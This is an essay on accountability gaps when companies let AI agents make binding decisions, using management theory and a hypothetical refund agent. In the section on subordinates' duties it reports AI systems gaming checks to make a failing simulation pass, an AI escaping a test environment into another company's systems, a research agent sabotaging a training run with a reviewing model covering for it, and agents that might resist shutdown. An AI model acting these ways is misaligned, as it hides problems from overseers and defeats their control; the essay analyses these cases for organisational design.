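# Accountability gaps when an organisation's AI agent can decide but no manager answers for it

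## What it means to answer for a decision in an organisation

Organisations divide decisions among people at different levels. Someone at one level decides, and someone at the level above can ask why and act on the answer. Management writers call this accountability, and until recently they could assume that a person had made the decision. Companies now hand some decisions to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as databases, email or payment systems. An AI agent in customer service can read a complaint, look up the order and refund the customer before any employee has seen the case. Who answers for that refund depends on what answering for a decision involves.

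### Authority, accountability, responsibility and liability

People use these four words interchangeably in everyday speech, but a simple example shows how they differ. A hotel chain puts an AI agent in charge of its booking inbox. A guest writes that her father has died and asks to cancel a non-refundable room. The agent cancels the booking and promises her a refund, which the chain's policy forbids.

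Decision authority is the power to make a decision that binds the organisation, not just recommend one. The agent had this authority because the chain had set up the inbox to send the agent's replies directly, in the hotel's name. If the agent had only drafted replies for a clerk to send or discard, the clerk would have held the authority.

A person is accountable if an authorised person or body can require them to explain their actions or results and bear the consequences. The front-office manager is accountable for the inbox if the general manager can ask her why the agent is giving rooms away and penalise her for it. Responsibility is broader and means having a duty, or deserving praise or blame, whether or not anyone can hold the person to account. A night porter who watched the agent give rooms away for weeks and told nobody bears some responsibility, even though the inbox is not part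 of his job and nobody will ask him about it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. If the chain refuses to pay and the guest sues and wins, the chain owes her the money. Liability can fall on an organisation without falling on anyone in it, so the front-office manager may never hear of the case.

### Jaques's managerial hierarchy

The management theorist Elliott Jaques spent some fifty-five years working out who should answer to whom in a company, and for what. He called his theory Requisite Organization, using "requisite" to mean required by the nature of things. The consultant Nancy Lee (2017) explains the theory to working managers in *The Practice of Managerial Leadership*, and Jaques edited the first five chapters for accuracy.

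Lee's subject is the managerial hierarchy, an organisation that employs people as individuals and gives each of them a manager. The shareholders elect a board, the board hires a chief executive, and the chief executive employs everyone else, directly or through others. Each manager answers to the level above for their own work and for the output of the people immediately below them, which creates an unbroken line of accountability. Many institutions don't fit this definition. Partners in a law firm have no managers, and in Lee's view the head of a university department is not a manager, because she does not answer for the work of its tenured professors.

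A manager is someone who is accountable to a superior for the results of other people's work. Lee distinguishes this sharply from "reporting to" someone. An employee may report to many people about many things, and receiving her reports doesn't make any of them her manager. Lee expects politics, buck-passing and excuses where a company leaves it unclear who is accountable for what.

Lee argues that managers should answer for results, and not only for effort, because they control what their subordinates cannot. Employees owe their employer their best efforts, honest advice, and timely warning if a task is going wrong. Once they have given these, they have no other way to change the result. The manager is responsible for the other things that shape it, such as the money, the priorities, the deadline, and how one person's work fits with another's. Lee gives the example of an employee who has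 to write a report. With six months he can track down every reference, but with one month he can manage only a cursory search, so Lee considers these different tasks even if the reports have the same title. If the one-month report is thin, much of the explanation has to come from the manager who set the deadline.

Taking advice does not make the advisers accountable for a manager's decision. Koplowitz, a consultant of Jaques's school, argues in *In Praise of Top-Down Decision Making in Managerial Hierarchies* that if a manager's ten subordinates all vote to go right, but the manager still judges after due consideration that left is better, the manager is obliged to go left. In his example, if a chief executive gives way to the vice-presidents for the sake of consensus and the strategy fails, the owner thanks the vice-presidents for their advice and may fire the chief executive.

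In strategy+business' *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, Betsy Watson, a former police chief and an associate of Jaques, says that when officers abuse or kill someone, the officers, the chief and the mayor tend to take the blame, while the ranks between the officers and the chief escape notice. Yet the officers' records, she says, invariably show a long run of minor complaints that nobody attended to. A lieutenant who had to answer for the officers' behaviour could have acted on those complaints.

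### The four minimum authorities

Jaques thought an organisation could not create accountability just by announcing it. A manager also needs certain powers over each immediate subordinate, and Lee lists four as the minimum.

The manager must be able to veto an appointment, because nobody can sensibly answer for the work of someone they believed from the start could not do it. The manager's own manager draws up the list of candidates, and the immediate manager need only be free to refuse. Lee notes that organisations often break this rule by asking their better managers to take on people who have failed elsewhere.

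The manager must also assign the tasks. A task in Lee's sense specifies a quantity, a quality, a completion time and the resources available, so whoever sets those terms has determined much of the outcome. If a more senior manager bypasses the immediate manager and assigns work directly, the immediate manager answers for somebody else's plan.

Third, the manager should judge how well a subordinate is working and decide merit pay within company policy. Lee insists that the manager make these decisions rather than recommend them. If a committee or a more distant executive decides instead, the subordinate has less reason to heed the person who is supposed to direct the work.

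Last, the manager must be able to remove a subordinate from the role if their work stays below the minimum after discussion and substantial coaching. Without this power, a manager would have to keep answering for work already judged unacceptable. Removal does not end the person's employment, which is with the organisation, so the manager's manager must look for another suitable role for them and, if there is none, decide on separation from the company.

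From these Lee draws the premise that managers without such authority cannot be held accountable for their subordinates' results. Much of the later argument about AI agents depends on this premise. It makes more sense as a claim about what holding managers accountable achieves, since boards can and do blame, demote or sack managers who had no say in anything. A powerless manager can report what happened but cannot explain it as the outcome of her own choices, and punishing her does not change the next decision, because she has no control over it. Punishing her is also unfair, though the argument would hold even for an employer who did not mind that.

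### What a superior can pass down

Authority reaches a front-line manager by delegation, from the owners through the board and the chief executive, but obligation is not passed on in the same way. Romme, in *Climbing up and down the hierarchy of accountability*, starts from Jaques's idea of hierarchy as a sequence of levels of accountability and describes two ladders built on it. The ladder of authority runs downwards and can have many rungs, because each person can delegate to the next. The ladder of responsibility runs upwards. Romme uses "responsibility" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the inner sense of obligation. People take this obligation on themselves; nobody can assign it to them, and they can hardly pass it to anyone else. Romme therefore doubts that this ladder will often have more than two rungs.

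One of his cases involves both. A Dutch company lost more than a third of its sales, and its chief executive saw no option but to lay off many staff. The next day, an employee called a meeting of his work unit. He proposed delaying the layoffs for a few weeks and having the threatened staff look for customers. He took the idea to general management and then to the board, which approved it. Everyone available took a one-day crash course in winning customers, and within several weeks they had brought in enough new projects to make the layoffs unnecessary. The employee felt obliged to act although nobody had assigned him responsibility for the company's survival, but he still needed the board's authority to carry out his plan.

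A company can delegate the power to decide through four or five levels by changing a few job descriptions or system permissions, and then find that nobody feels responsible for the outcome.

### The controllability principle

Management accountants have a rule, the controllability principle, for matching what managers answer for to what they can do. According to Cengage's *Management Control Systems* (2018), a textbook chapter, a company should assign to a manager's unit only the costs that the manager can significantly influence. It can remove the other items from the manager's report, or leave them in and show their effect separately.

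The chapter gives the example of a unit that has a budget of £5 per item and expects to produce 20,000 items in the month, at a cost of £100,000. Sales exceed the forecast, so the unit produces 24,000 items and spends £105,000. The manager has overspent the original budget by £5,000. But the manager did not cause the rise in sales, and 24,000 items at £5 each should have cost £120,000. The unit has therefore underspent by £15,000 on the part that the manager could influence.

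Jaques and the accountants both tie accountability to the means of affecting the result. *Authority and Accountability in Hierarchies*, a theoretical study of middle managers, treats this link as the basis of responsibility accounting, the practice of tracing costs and revenues to the manager of each unit. The managerial activities in its model (giving direction and support, monitoring performance, hiring and contracting) are close to Jaques's four powers. Jaques wants the immediate manager to hold all four, but the model gives different reasons for assigning each activity, which suggests that the best person to do the hiring may not always be the best person to monitor.

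A deeper disagreement is about luck. Lee accepts that results depend on prevailing conditions as well as on the manager's decisions, but still has the manager answer for them. An accountant applying the controllability principle would try to exclude the effect of those conditions. When managers are accountable for a result they don't control, the accountant removes the item from their report, whereas Jaques would keep them accountable and give them the missing power. If several departments each influence a decision a little, the accountant's remedy risks leaving no manager accountable, since an item removed from one manager's report is not automatically added to another's.

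According to the textbook itself, the principle is hard to apply because most things are partly controllable. A production manager cannot set the price of a raw material but can look for a substitute when the price rises. The manager will have less reason to look if head office has classed the price as uncontrollable.

Companies seem to ignore the principle more often than they follow it. *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010) drew together 102 field studies and found that in most situations managers answered for more than they controlled. Accountability closely matched control in only a few tasks and functions, where the work consisted of exploiting what the company already did. Simons calls the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap" and suggests that senior managers want it, to push people to innovate and work across departments.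 The results of a survey of 432 business managers, summarised in Emory Goizueta's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior*, are consistent with this. Managers whose performance measures lay further outside their control were under more stress, but they also interpreted their roles more flexibly and went to their peers for solutions to problems they could not solve alone.

These findings count against a strict reading of Jaques's premise, because a manager can usefully answer for somewhat more than she commands. But they do not refute it. Simons draws propositions from clustered cases without testing them, and the survey relies on managers' self-reports. More importantly, managers in both studies who answered for more than they commanded still had ways to exert influence, such as persuading a colleague or reinterpreting their role. We can infer little from either study about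 a manager who cannot influence the decision at all.

### How far to trust Jaques

Jaques's critics have called him rigid, mechanistic, a fascist and a Taylorist, after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who broke factory work down into timed movements. According to *strategy+business*, some business-school professors forbade students to discuss him in class. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about Requisite Organization*, published by his supporters at the Global Organization Design Society, traces the theory to a 17-year research project at the Glacier Metal Company in London and lists "too static, rigid, mechanical" among the likely objections.

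Understandably, most of the hostility to Jaques's theory concerns its claims about levels of work and ability. Jaques sorted jobs into eight levels, or strata, by the length of their longest task, from under three months for a machinist to between 50 and 100 years for the head of one of the largest corporations. He held that people are born with differing capacities for complex work, that they rise by about one level every fifteen years, and that managers should be one level more capable than their subordinates.

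Jaques's ideas have also had little testing. He had been consulting since the 1950s, yet by the time he was 83 no organisation had put them completely into practice, and only half a dozen had begun. In one of these, the police department of Oakland, California, lieutenants took charge of a neighbourhood around the clock instead of for a single shift, and recorded crime in the area fell by 25 per cent. The fall is encouraging, but it proves little without a comparison area, because crime rates change for many reasons. Koplowitz cites a correlation of 0.93 between how capable managers judged their employees to be and the most complex form of reasoning those employees used in an interview. The figure comes from Jaques and Kathryn Cason, his wife and collaborator, and it concerns capability, not accountability. Koplowitz grants that few organisations apply the whole framework. The Global Organization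 Design Society's *How Solid Is Requisite Organization?* recounts that he also pressed Jaques, over more than ten years of friendship, on which parts of it were science.

The case for the four authorities does not depend on the strata. A reader can reject inborn levels of capability and the hundred-year task, and still think that someone who cannot refuse, direct, judge or remove a subordinate is badly placed to answer for that subordinate's work. But this view rests on an argument about what accountability is for. No experiment has shown that three of the authorities are too few, or that a manager with all four gets better results than one without them.

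### Organisations without managers

Few companies have managed to avoid problems between managers and their subordinates by having no managers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethinking Hierarchy* finds that bosses and corporate hierarchies have proved extremely resilient despite enthusiasm for flat organisations. Even the celebrated exceptions usually have a boss somewhere. Romme points out that at Valve, which is known for letting employees start and stop their own projects, the owner keeps the final say on wages, recruitment and dismissal. He also argues that holacracy, a system that replaces job titles and reporting lines with self-organising "circles", still has a robust ladder of authority.

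When the online retailer Zappos adopted holacracy, its chief executive told employees to embrace the system or take a buyout. Romme regards this ultimatum as an arbitrary use of absolute authority that left many of them confused. Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, says about 18 per cent of employees left, and instead blames the lack of any automatic means of gathering information once the managers who used to relay it had gone.

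Lin believes AI now supplies that means. He describes a payments company that has cut its workforce by nearly 40 per cent and abolished the titles of vice-president, director and manager. It has reduced its management layers to two or three and aims to reach zero. An AI system is meant to gather and share the information that managers once passed up and down. Some people still have the title of "directly responsible individual". They own the outcomes that customers experience, put together the teams they need, and are personally accountable for the result. Lin does not explain who would hold them to account if there were no management layers above them. Someone still needs to answer for decisions after the manager's title is gone, and it may be harder to see whether anyone does when the organisation chart no longer shows that role.

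### A retailer's refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer lets an AI agent decide its refunds. The agent handles 5,000 requests a day and can grant or refuse each one, up to $200, without asking anyone, so it could pay out as much as $1 million a day. Its decisions bind the retailer, so it holds decision authority in the full sense.

A team lead runs the refund desk and hears from the customers who object. The team lead's manager, the head of customer service, sets the refund policy and answers to the chief operating officer. An internal platform team outside this reporting line connects the agent to the order and payment systems and maintains its instructions. An outside vendor supplies the AI model the agent runs on and occasionally updates it.

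When clerks handled refunds, it was easy to trace who answered for each decision. A clerk who refunded $180 for a coat the customer never returned had to explain it to the team lead, who answered to the head of customer service for that clerk's refunds. This was reasonable because the team lead could have rejected the clerk at the start, and was free to assign the clerk's work, judge it, and remove the clerk from the role.

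Now the agent refunds 300 such coats over a weekend, at a cost of $54,000. On Monday the chief operating officer asks the head of customer service what happened, and the head of customer service asks the team lead. Suppose the team lead did not choose the agent and cannot change its instructions or turn it off. The platform team could rewrite the instructions within the hour, but its manager judges it on whether the systems stay up, and nobody has ever asked it to answer for a refund. The vendor owes the retailer whatever the contract provides, but it reports to no manager there. The retailer might list the team lead as the agent's named owner, the person it designates to answer for the agent's decisions. That would complete the paperwork without giving the team lead any control over the refunds or making anyone who has that control answer for them.

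The retailer noticed the accountability gap because it lost $54,000, but the gap also existed on the Friday, when every refund was correct. An accountability gap exists when a decision is binding, whether good or bad, but no person both answers to a superior for it and has the powers needed to do so.

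## Whether an AI agent can be anyone's subordinate

A clerk on the refund desk was the team lead's subordinate in that the team lead held four powers over the clerk, and the clerk owed the team lead certain duties in return. Putting the refund agent in the clerk's place on the organisation chart does not create those powers or duties.

### Who holds the four powers over the refund agent

The retailer might divide the powers like this without anyone having planned it.

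| Power | Over a clerk | Over the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Veto the appointment | Team lead | Procurement picks the vendor, and the vendor picks each new version of the model |
| Assign the work | Team lead | The head of customer service writes the policy, and the platform team turns it into instructions |
| Appraise | Team lead | The team lead hears the complaints, and the platform team sees the logs |
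| Remove from the role | Team lead | The platform team can switch the agent off, and the vendor can withdraw the model |

Procurement staff compare prices and security certificates, and the team lead may first hear of the agent on the day it goes live. Even a team lead who had approved the original choice would soon lose the benefit of doing so, because the vendor can replace the model under the same product name. If the new version classifies more items as "damaged" than the old one did, the retailer's refund standards change without anyone at the retailer deciding to change them.

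Ransbotham and Kiron, a management scholar and an editor at MIT Sloan Management Review, note that in large companies technology executives ordinarily decide on pilots, vendors and infrastructure, while other executives deal with markets and people. This division does little harm when the company is buying a database, but when it buys an AI agent for customer service, the technology executives are in effect making a staffing decision for that department.

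The power to assign work is split even further. The head of customer service decides that the retailer refunds damaged items within 30 days, someone on the platform team writes that into the agent's instructions, and the vendor's training determines how the model interprets whatever the instructions leave open. With a human clerk, the team lead could settle such questions in person. Even within one team, it can be unclear who is in charge of an agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of people's reactions to an agent that serves a whole team, found that people were unsure who controlled it and who could give it feedback. Single-user software avoids this problem because one person gives all the commands.

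The team lead may well be the best person to appraise the agent, since angry customers ring her. But her opinion alone doesn't change how the agent behaves. Merit pay gave a clerk a reason to heed her, and an agent has no pay. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports one manager's comment that nobody was going to give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus. A bad appraisal matters only if it reaches someone who can rewrite the agent's instructions, so the team lead has to file a request with the platform team like everyone else.

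Whether an agent can be removed depends partly on who can switch it off and partly on what happens afterwards. If the retailer has let most of its clerks go, switching the agent off stops the refunds, so a manager who has the authority to do it may not dare.

Outsiders can also remove an agent whose work nobody has criticised. Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recounts in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. Any business running an agent on either model would have lost that agent, however well it was working.

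Dividing the powers can be reasonable. Many companies have a human resources department that does much of the hiring. The retailer has a problem because the people who hold the powers don't answer for refunds.

The reporting lines of customer service and the platform team may meet only at the chief executive. She could order either side to change the agent, so on a strict reading of Jaques she is its immediate manager. But she is unlikely to know how it treats unreturned coats, and if the company had forty such agents, she would have forty more subordinates. She also cannot stop the vendor from updating its model unless the contract allows it or the company changes vendor.

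### What a subordinate owes in return

Lee's managers can answer for work they do not watch because their employees owe them best efforts, honest advice and timely warning. The team lead could spend Saturday at home because she expected a clerk to ring her if forty people claimed for unreturned coats in one afternoon.

Agents don't get bored or leave early, but they can work towards the wrong goal. DeBardeleben imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer by reading the output, changing the settings and running the job again. If the job is failing because the simulated system really is unstable, the agent could make it finish by loosening the error tolerance or removing the diagnostic that reveals the instability. Either change would complete the task but hide what the scientists needed to know. Similarly, the refund agent could do well by paying every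 request if the platform team measured it on how many it closed.

In a similar case in July 2026, an AI system escaped from its test environment through an unknown software flaw during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. It broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to calling this a model going rogue. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploits and had reduced its tendency to refuse, and the system kept pursuing its objective after the containment failed.

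By that account, the system's effort was hard to fault, but it failed to report that circumstances had changed. A human tester who found himself inside another company's servers would have had a duty to phone his employer straight away.

Agents can also fail to tell a manager when they object to an assignment. DeBardeleben cites simulated deployments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. A second AI model reviewing the record shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage. An employee who thinks an assignment is wrong should tell the manager so honestly, and a manager can hardly answer for work that a subordinate is secretly sabotaging.

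These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often ordinary business agents fail to raise a problem in time. Anthropic's cases were simulations, and OpenAI had deliberately loosened its models' restraints.

A more mundane obstacle for the refund agent is that a call to a language model often carries no memory of earlier calls unless developers build that in, as DeBardeleben notes. If the retailer's agent handles each request separately, it can't tell the three-hundredth coat from the first, so it has no pattern to report. Someone would have to build a monitor that counts coats to detect one.

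ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* recommends that businesses define when an agent must stop and refer a case to a person. For example, the platform team could write a rule that pauses refunds after twenty unreturned items in an hour. Such a rule is useful, but unlike a clerk's duty to warn, it covers only problems that somebody foresaw. A capable model may also notice some unforeseen problems, though the team lead has less reason to count on it than on a clerk.

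Vague instructions make the problem worse. The Systems Thinker's *Accountability Leadership* describes a conscientious subordinate who is unsure what her boss wants, makes her best guess, and learns when she reports her progress months later that she guessed wrong. An agent given a vague refund policy must also choose an interpretation. If it handles 5,000 requests a day, it will have applied that interpretation 35,000 times within a week.

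A warning also helps only if the person receiving it is willing to listen. Some participants in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* strongly resisted having the agent direct or nudge them, and one compared it to being "babysat". The team lead may resent software telling her that her refund policy is wrong, even if it is.

### Sanctions that act before the decision

Even if an agent performed all these duties reliably, DeBardeleben would still hold that delegating to it differs from delegating to a person, because the agent and the person stand to lose different things.

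When an institution gives someone authority, it relies partly on that person knowing they could be disciplined for misusing it. A computational scientist who considers loosening a check to make a run look successful knows she may be disciplined for it later. The institution may never find out, and its discipline may be weak or unfair, but the possibility of discipline can still affect her decision.

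If an AI agent loosens the same check, engineers may retrain the model, restrict its tools or end the deployment, and the organisation may pay for the damage. The agent had no career or professional standing at stake when it chose the action, so the consequences fall only on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

He expects many AI systems to outperform many people on many tasks, and he takes no position on whether these systems are conscious. He argues that alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend, serves a different purpose from accountability. An organisation might have a well-behaved agent and still have nobody whose prospects depended on the decision when it was made.

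In the retailer's case, the chief operating officer could threaten to demote the team lead over the coats. If clerks had been doing the agent's work, the team lead could in turn have threatened a careless clerk with losing their place on the desk, but the team lead has no equivalent threat to use on the agent.

A defender of AI agents can reply that training already serves the purpose of sanctions. Developers reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, so the model is disposed to act in certain ways before it handles its first refund request. An operator can also shut down a bad agent, much as an employer can dismiss a bad clerk. The employer cares about the threat of dismissal because it improves the clerk's decisions. If training improves the agent's decisions by as much, it is hard to see what the employer has lost. Training may even have an advantage, since the threat of dismissal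 may not deter a clerk who thinks nobody will catch him.

DeBardeleben answers that retraining changes an artefact, whereas a sanction changes the future of the person who acted. This is true, but it does not explain why the difference should matter to a retailer, which wants fewer wrong refunds and does not care whether anyone suffers for them.

What a model learns can differ from what its developers intended. If the deployment rewards finishing the task strongly enough, a model may take a shortcut even when it predicts that the shortcut will hide a problem. A clerk who fears dismissal has reason to avoid anything that would anger the employer, including things the employer never thought to forbid. A model's training covers unforeseen cases only as far as the model generalises from what it learned. That varies by model, and this difference between clerks and models could shrink as models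 improve.

The comparison with shutdown is weaker, because the prospect of being switched off can deter an agent only if it has a stake in continuing to run. DeBardeleben says most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves. He warns against giving them such preferences, because an agent that wanted to keep its position might hide its defects or resist being turned off. For now, shutting down an agent stops it from issuing more bad refunds, but the prospect of shutdown doesn't discourage it from issuing them beforehand.

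Even if training were a perfect substitute for sanctions, the vendor would do the training. When the team lead disciplined a clerk, she used her own power over her desk. The vendor trains a model for all its customers, and one retailer's team lead cannot tell the vendor to make the model stricter about coats. Training may make an agent behave as well as a good employee, but the manager who has to answer for that behaviour still does not control it.

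*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that the law should create incentives for AI agents themselves. It argues that tracing each agent to a human who answers for it, which it calls "thin" identity, would address only a small share of the harm. If a Walmart employee commits murder, a manager generally did not direct it, so the law needs a way to hold the employee to account as well as the company. The paper argues for the same option for AI agents. This would require "thick" identity, which means identifying separate agents with stable, coherent goals and attributing actions to them.

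The argument assumes that agents will have goals of their own and pursue them in ways their principals cannot predict. It also assumes that an agent stays the same long enough to be penalised. If the vendor updates the model on Sunday night, the retailer can't easily say whether the agent running on Monday is the one that refunded the coats.

### Agent as employee, agent as tool

Many companies have begun to describe agents as staff. IT-Online reports a survey by Boston Consulting Group and MIT Sloan Management Review in which 35 per cent of organisations had started using agentic AI, and 76 per cent of respondents saw it as more like a coworker than a tool. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, conclude that companies must treat agents as workers to benefit fully from them. In a separate MIT Sloan Management Review panel, 69 per cent agreed that agentic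 AI needs new management approaches and 25 per cent disagreed, but people could agree with that whether they see agents as coworkers or as tools.

Calling an AI agent an employee should not relieve any manager of accountability. In Jaques's hierarchy, a manager answers for a subordinate's output, so if the agent is someone's subordinate, that person answers for all of its output. The problem arises when a company calls the agent an employee but gives no one a manager's powers over it. The consultancy Bain advises companies to treat each agent like an employee, with its own identity, credentials and job description, but makes the person who authorised an action accountable for it. That person need not be a manager. For the refund agent, it could be an engineer who approved a standing permission months ago and has never read the refund policy.

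If the agent is a tool, the person using it answers for the result, just as an accountant answers for the figures in her spreadsheet. This works well for a clerk who asks an AI model to draft a reply and reads it before sending. But the refund agent has no such user. Nobody opened it to deal with a particular coat, and the team lead did not choose it and cannot adjust it. ITPro warns that calling an agent a "colleague" can suggest that it has judgement and responsibility of its own, while calling it a "tool" can hide its ability to act across several systems.

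How well either description fits depends on who or what makes the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares AI systems in three kinds of work. In healthcare, the systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, but clinicians made the final decision and remained accountable for it, which is close to using a tool. In the management cases, workers organised their work around the system's output by default. In finance, the system made the decision and workers had to explain it to customers. Their position was much like that of the retailer's team lead, who speaks for decisions she did not make.

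The comparison between an AI agent and an employee partly holds even if the agent owes no one anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent is not a legal person and cannot enter an employment contract, but that someone still has to define what it may do and how its work ends. It proposes a written, partly machine-readable mandate that limits the agent's actions as it runs. The people or companies responsible for the agent would sign it, and the agent would be its subject but not a party to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers management structures designed for people a reasonable starting point, but leaves open whether they are best for agents, which may not share human constraints.

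### Managers reviewing an AI "employee"

The choice of word may affect how carefully people check the work. Wiles and colleagues, from Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

In a second session, 857 of them took part in an experiment. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), gives the dates as 9–16 January 2026. The researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had twenty minutes to review five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions or budgets. Everyone in a given field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about the author. They told 261 managers that they had used an AI tool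 to write the drafts, 274 that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and 278 that a human employee called Alex had.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It did have effects among managers whose organisations already listed agents on their charts. The researchers scored accuracy by combining the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Managers in this subgroup scored 44 out of 100 on the AI tool's drafts and about 7 points lower on ALEX-3's. Their requests for an additional reviewer rose from 50 to 72 per cent. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 points fewer and the AI system about 8 points more.

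The experiment's payments make it harder to interpret the rise in requests for review as buck-passing. When a second reviewer was free, almost every manager asked for one, so the researchers relied on a version that rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most. In the subgroup, the ALEX-3 label made managers more likely to choose correctly by this standard. They had checked the documents less well, so asking for help was often the right choice.

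In PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026), Wiles explains the shift by saying that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve did. Yet the managers did not treat ALEX-3 quite like a person either, since the human Alex produced no comparable fall in accuracy. An editor's note introducing a repost of O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) quotes the researchers' description of AI employees as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates."

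The result is provisional for several reasons. The paper is a preliminary draft from March 2026. If the survey's 23 per cent also held among those who finished, the subgroup had fewer than 200 managers, split across three labels. The public registration contains no mention of an analysis by organisation chart. The estimated differences in accountability between the two kinds of organisation are significant only at the 10 per cent level, weaker than the usual 5 per cent.

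The researchers also did not assign managers to organisations, so something else about these workplaces could explain the pattern. They checked managers' use of AI, industry and company size, and none of these reproduced the pattern. The wording also differed in more than the label. The finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on their team for six months, and people may check a familiar assistant's work less closely. The human Alex had also been there for six months, which suggests that familiarity alone was not the cause.

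The version that reached a wider audience is less careful than the draft. Boston Consulting Group's summary of the Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports an 18 per cent fall in errors found by managers in general. The draft supports a claim only about managers in organisations that had already put agents on their organisation charts.

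## Approval by people who cannot check what they approve

After losing $54,000 on unreturned coats, the retailer could require a person to approve each refund before the agent pays it. This would give the decision back to someone who answers to a manager. But the reviewer can explain a refund only if she had the time and information to check it.

### The responsibility vacuum

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) examines what happens when reviewers cannot check what they approve. It focuses on software teams in which AI agents produce code changes, automated tests run on those changes, and a person signs off before release. It extends the argument to any work that combines a high volume of automated decisions with individual human approval, including payments.

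The argument depends on two properties, authority and capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they hold the formal right to trigger it, its effect is irreversible or binds outsiders, and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker. They can have authority without understanding the decision. Someone has capacity for a decision if, in the time available, they can work out what went into it, how that led to the outcome and how it could be wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. This requires time, attention and access to the original material as well as expertise. A clerk with twenty years on the refund desk lacks capacity for a coat refund if she can't see whether the warehouse received the coat.

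A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it. Romanchuk and Bondar write this formally, with D for the decision and E for any entity:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been made and no one had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to check it. The reviewer who signed may have had the authority, and an engineer who later studied the logs may have had the capacity, but the vacuum remains as long as they are different people.

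This is close to an accountability gap but not the same. There is no vacuum when a sole owner approves and understands every refund, although she has no superior to answer to. Nor is there one when a reviewer understands every refund, even if she has no power over the agent that keeps recommending bad ones. The word "entity" is also a problem because, taken literally, it would allow an AI agent to fill the vacuum itself if the company gave it formal authority and it understood each case well enough. Romanchuk and Bondar evidently don't intend this, since they say that handing authority to automated systems formalises the vacuum without resolving it.

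They use two rates to explain how a vacuum arises. G is the number of decisions needing approval that the agents generate in a given time, and H is the number a person can meaningfully verify in that time. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision. As G rises above H, she has less time for each, and once G exceeds H by some factor τ, she has less than the minimum needed to understand one. They argue that approval then no longer depends on checking, and the reviewer relies on substitute signals such as a message that all tests passed. They call this "ritual review" and describe the change as a phase transition, not a gradual loss of quality.

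They claim the result under five conditions:

1. The rate of decisions can exceed any fixed human capacity.
2. Approval requires a formal human action, such as a recorded signature.
3. Nobody owns decisions by the batch, so each needs its own approval.
4. The organisation favours volume over depth of checking.
5. The organisation attributes authority to individual decisions, not to a batch or a whole system.

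They also limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Within those limits, they say, better tools or training can move the threshold but cannot remove it, because a company can always run more agents.

### One reviewer and 5,000 refunds

Suppose the retailer's reviewer needs four minutes to read a customer's message, look up the order and check the warehouse record. If she has 6.5 hours a day for this, she can verify about 97 cases. The agent sends her 5,000 a day, about 51 times as many. If she signs all of them, she has about 4.7 seconds for each.

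If she refused to sign what she hadn't read, she would get through 97 approvals a day, and about 24,500 customers would be waiting after five days. Her manager would soon ask her to go faster, which is the pressure the fourth condition describes.

The retailer could also hire more reviewers or require approval for fewer refunds. Suppose it requires approval only for refunds above $190, and 200 requests a day exceed that amount.

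| Refunds needing approval each day | Reviewers | Load as a multiple of capacity | Time for each refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 51 | 4.7 seconds |
| 5,000 | 52 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 | just under 2 minutes |
| 200 | 3 | 0.7 | nearly 6 minutes |

Three reviewers can comfortably verify the 200 expensive refunds, so each one is approved by someone who understands it. Doing the same for all 5,000 would mean hiring 52 reviewers and rebuilding most of the department the retailer meant to automate.

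The agent again decides the other 4,800 refunds, including those for every $180 coat, and could still pay out up to $912,000 a day on them. Romanchuk and Bondar's five conditions no longer hold for these refunds, because nobody has to sign them, but a refund can still meet the definition of a vacuum if nobody with authority over it understands it. Concentrating on expensive cases protects the retailer against a few large mistakes, but not against a small mistake that the agent repeats 300 times.

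### Why more automated checks can widen the gap

Companies often add automated checks after someone approves a bad decision. In software, these run in a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which tests each change before a person approves it. The pipeline can show that the code builds and passes the existing tests, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the change does what its author intended.

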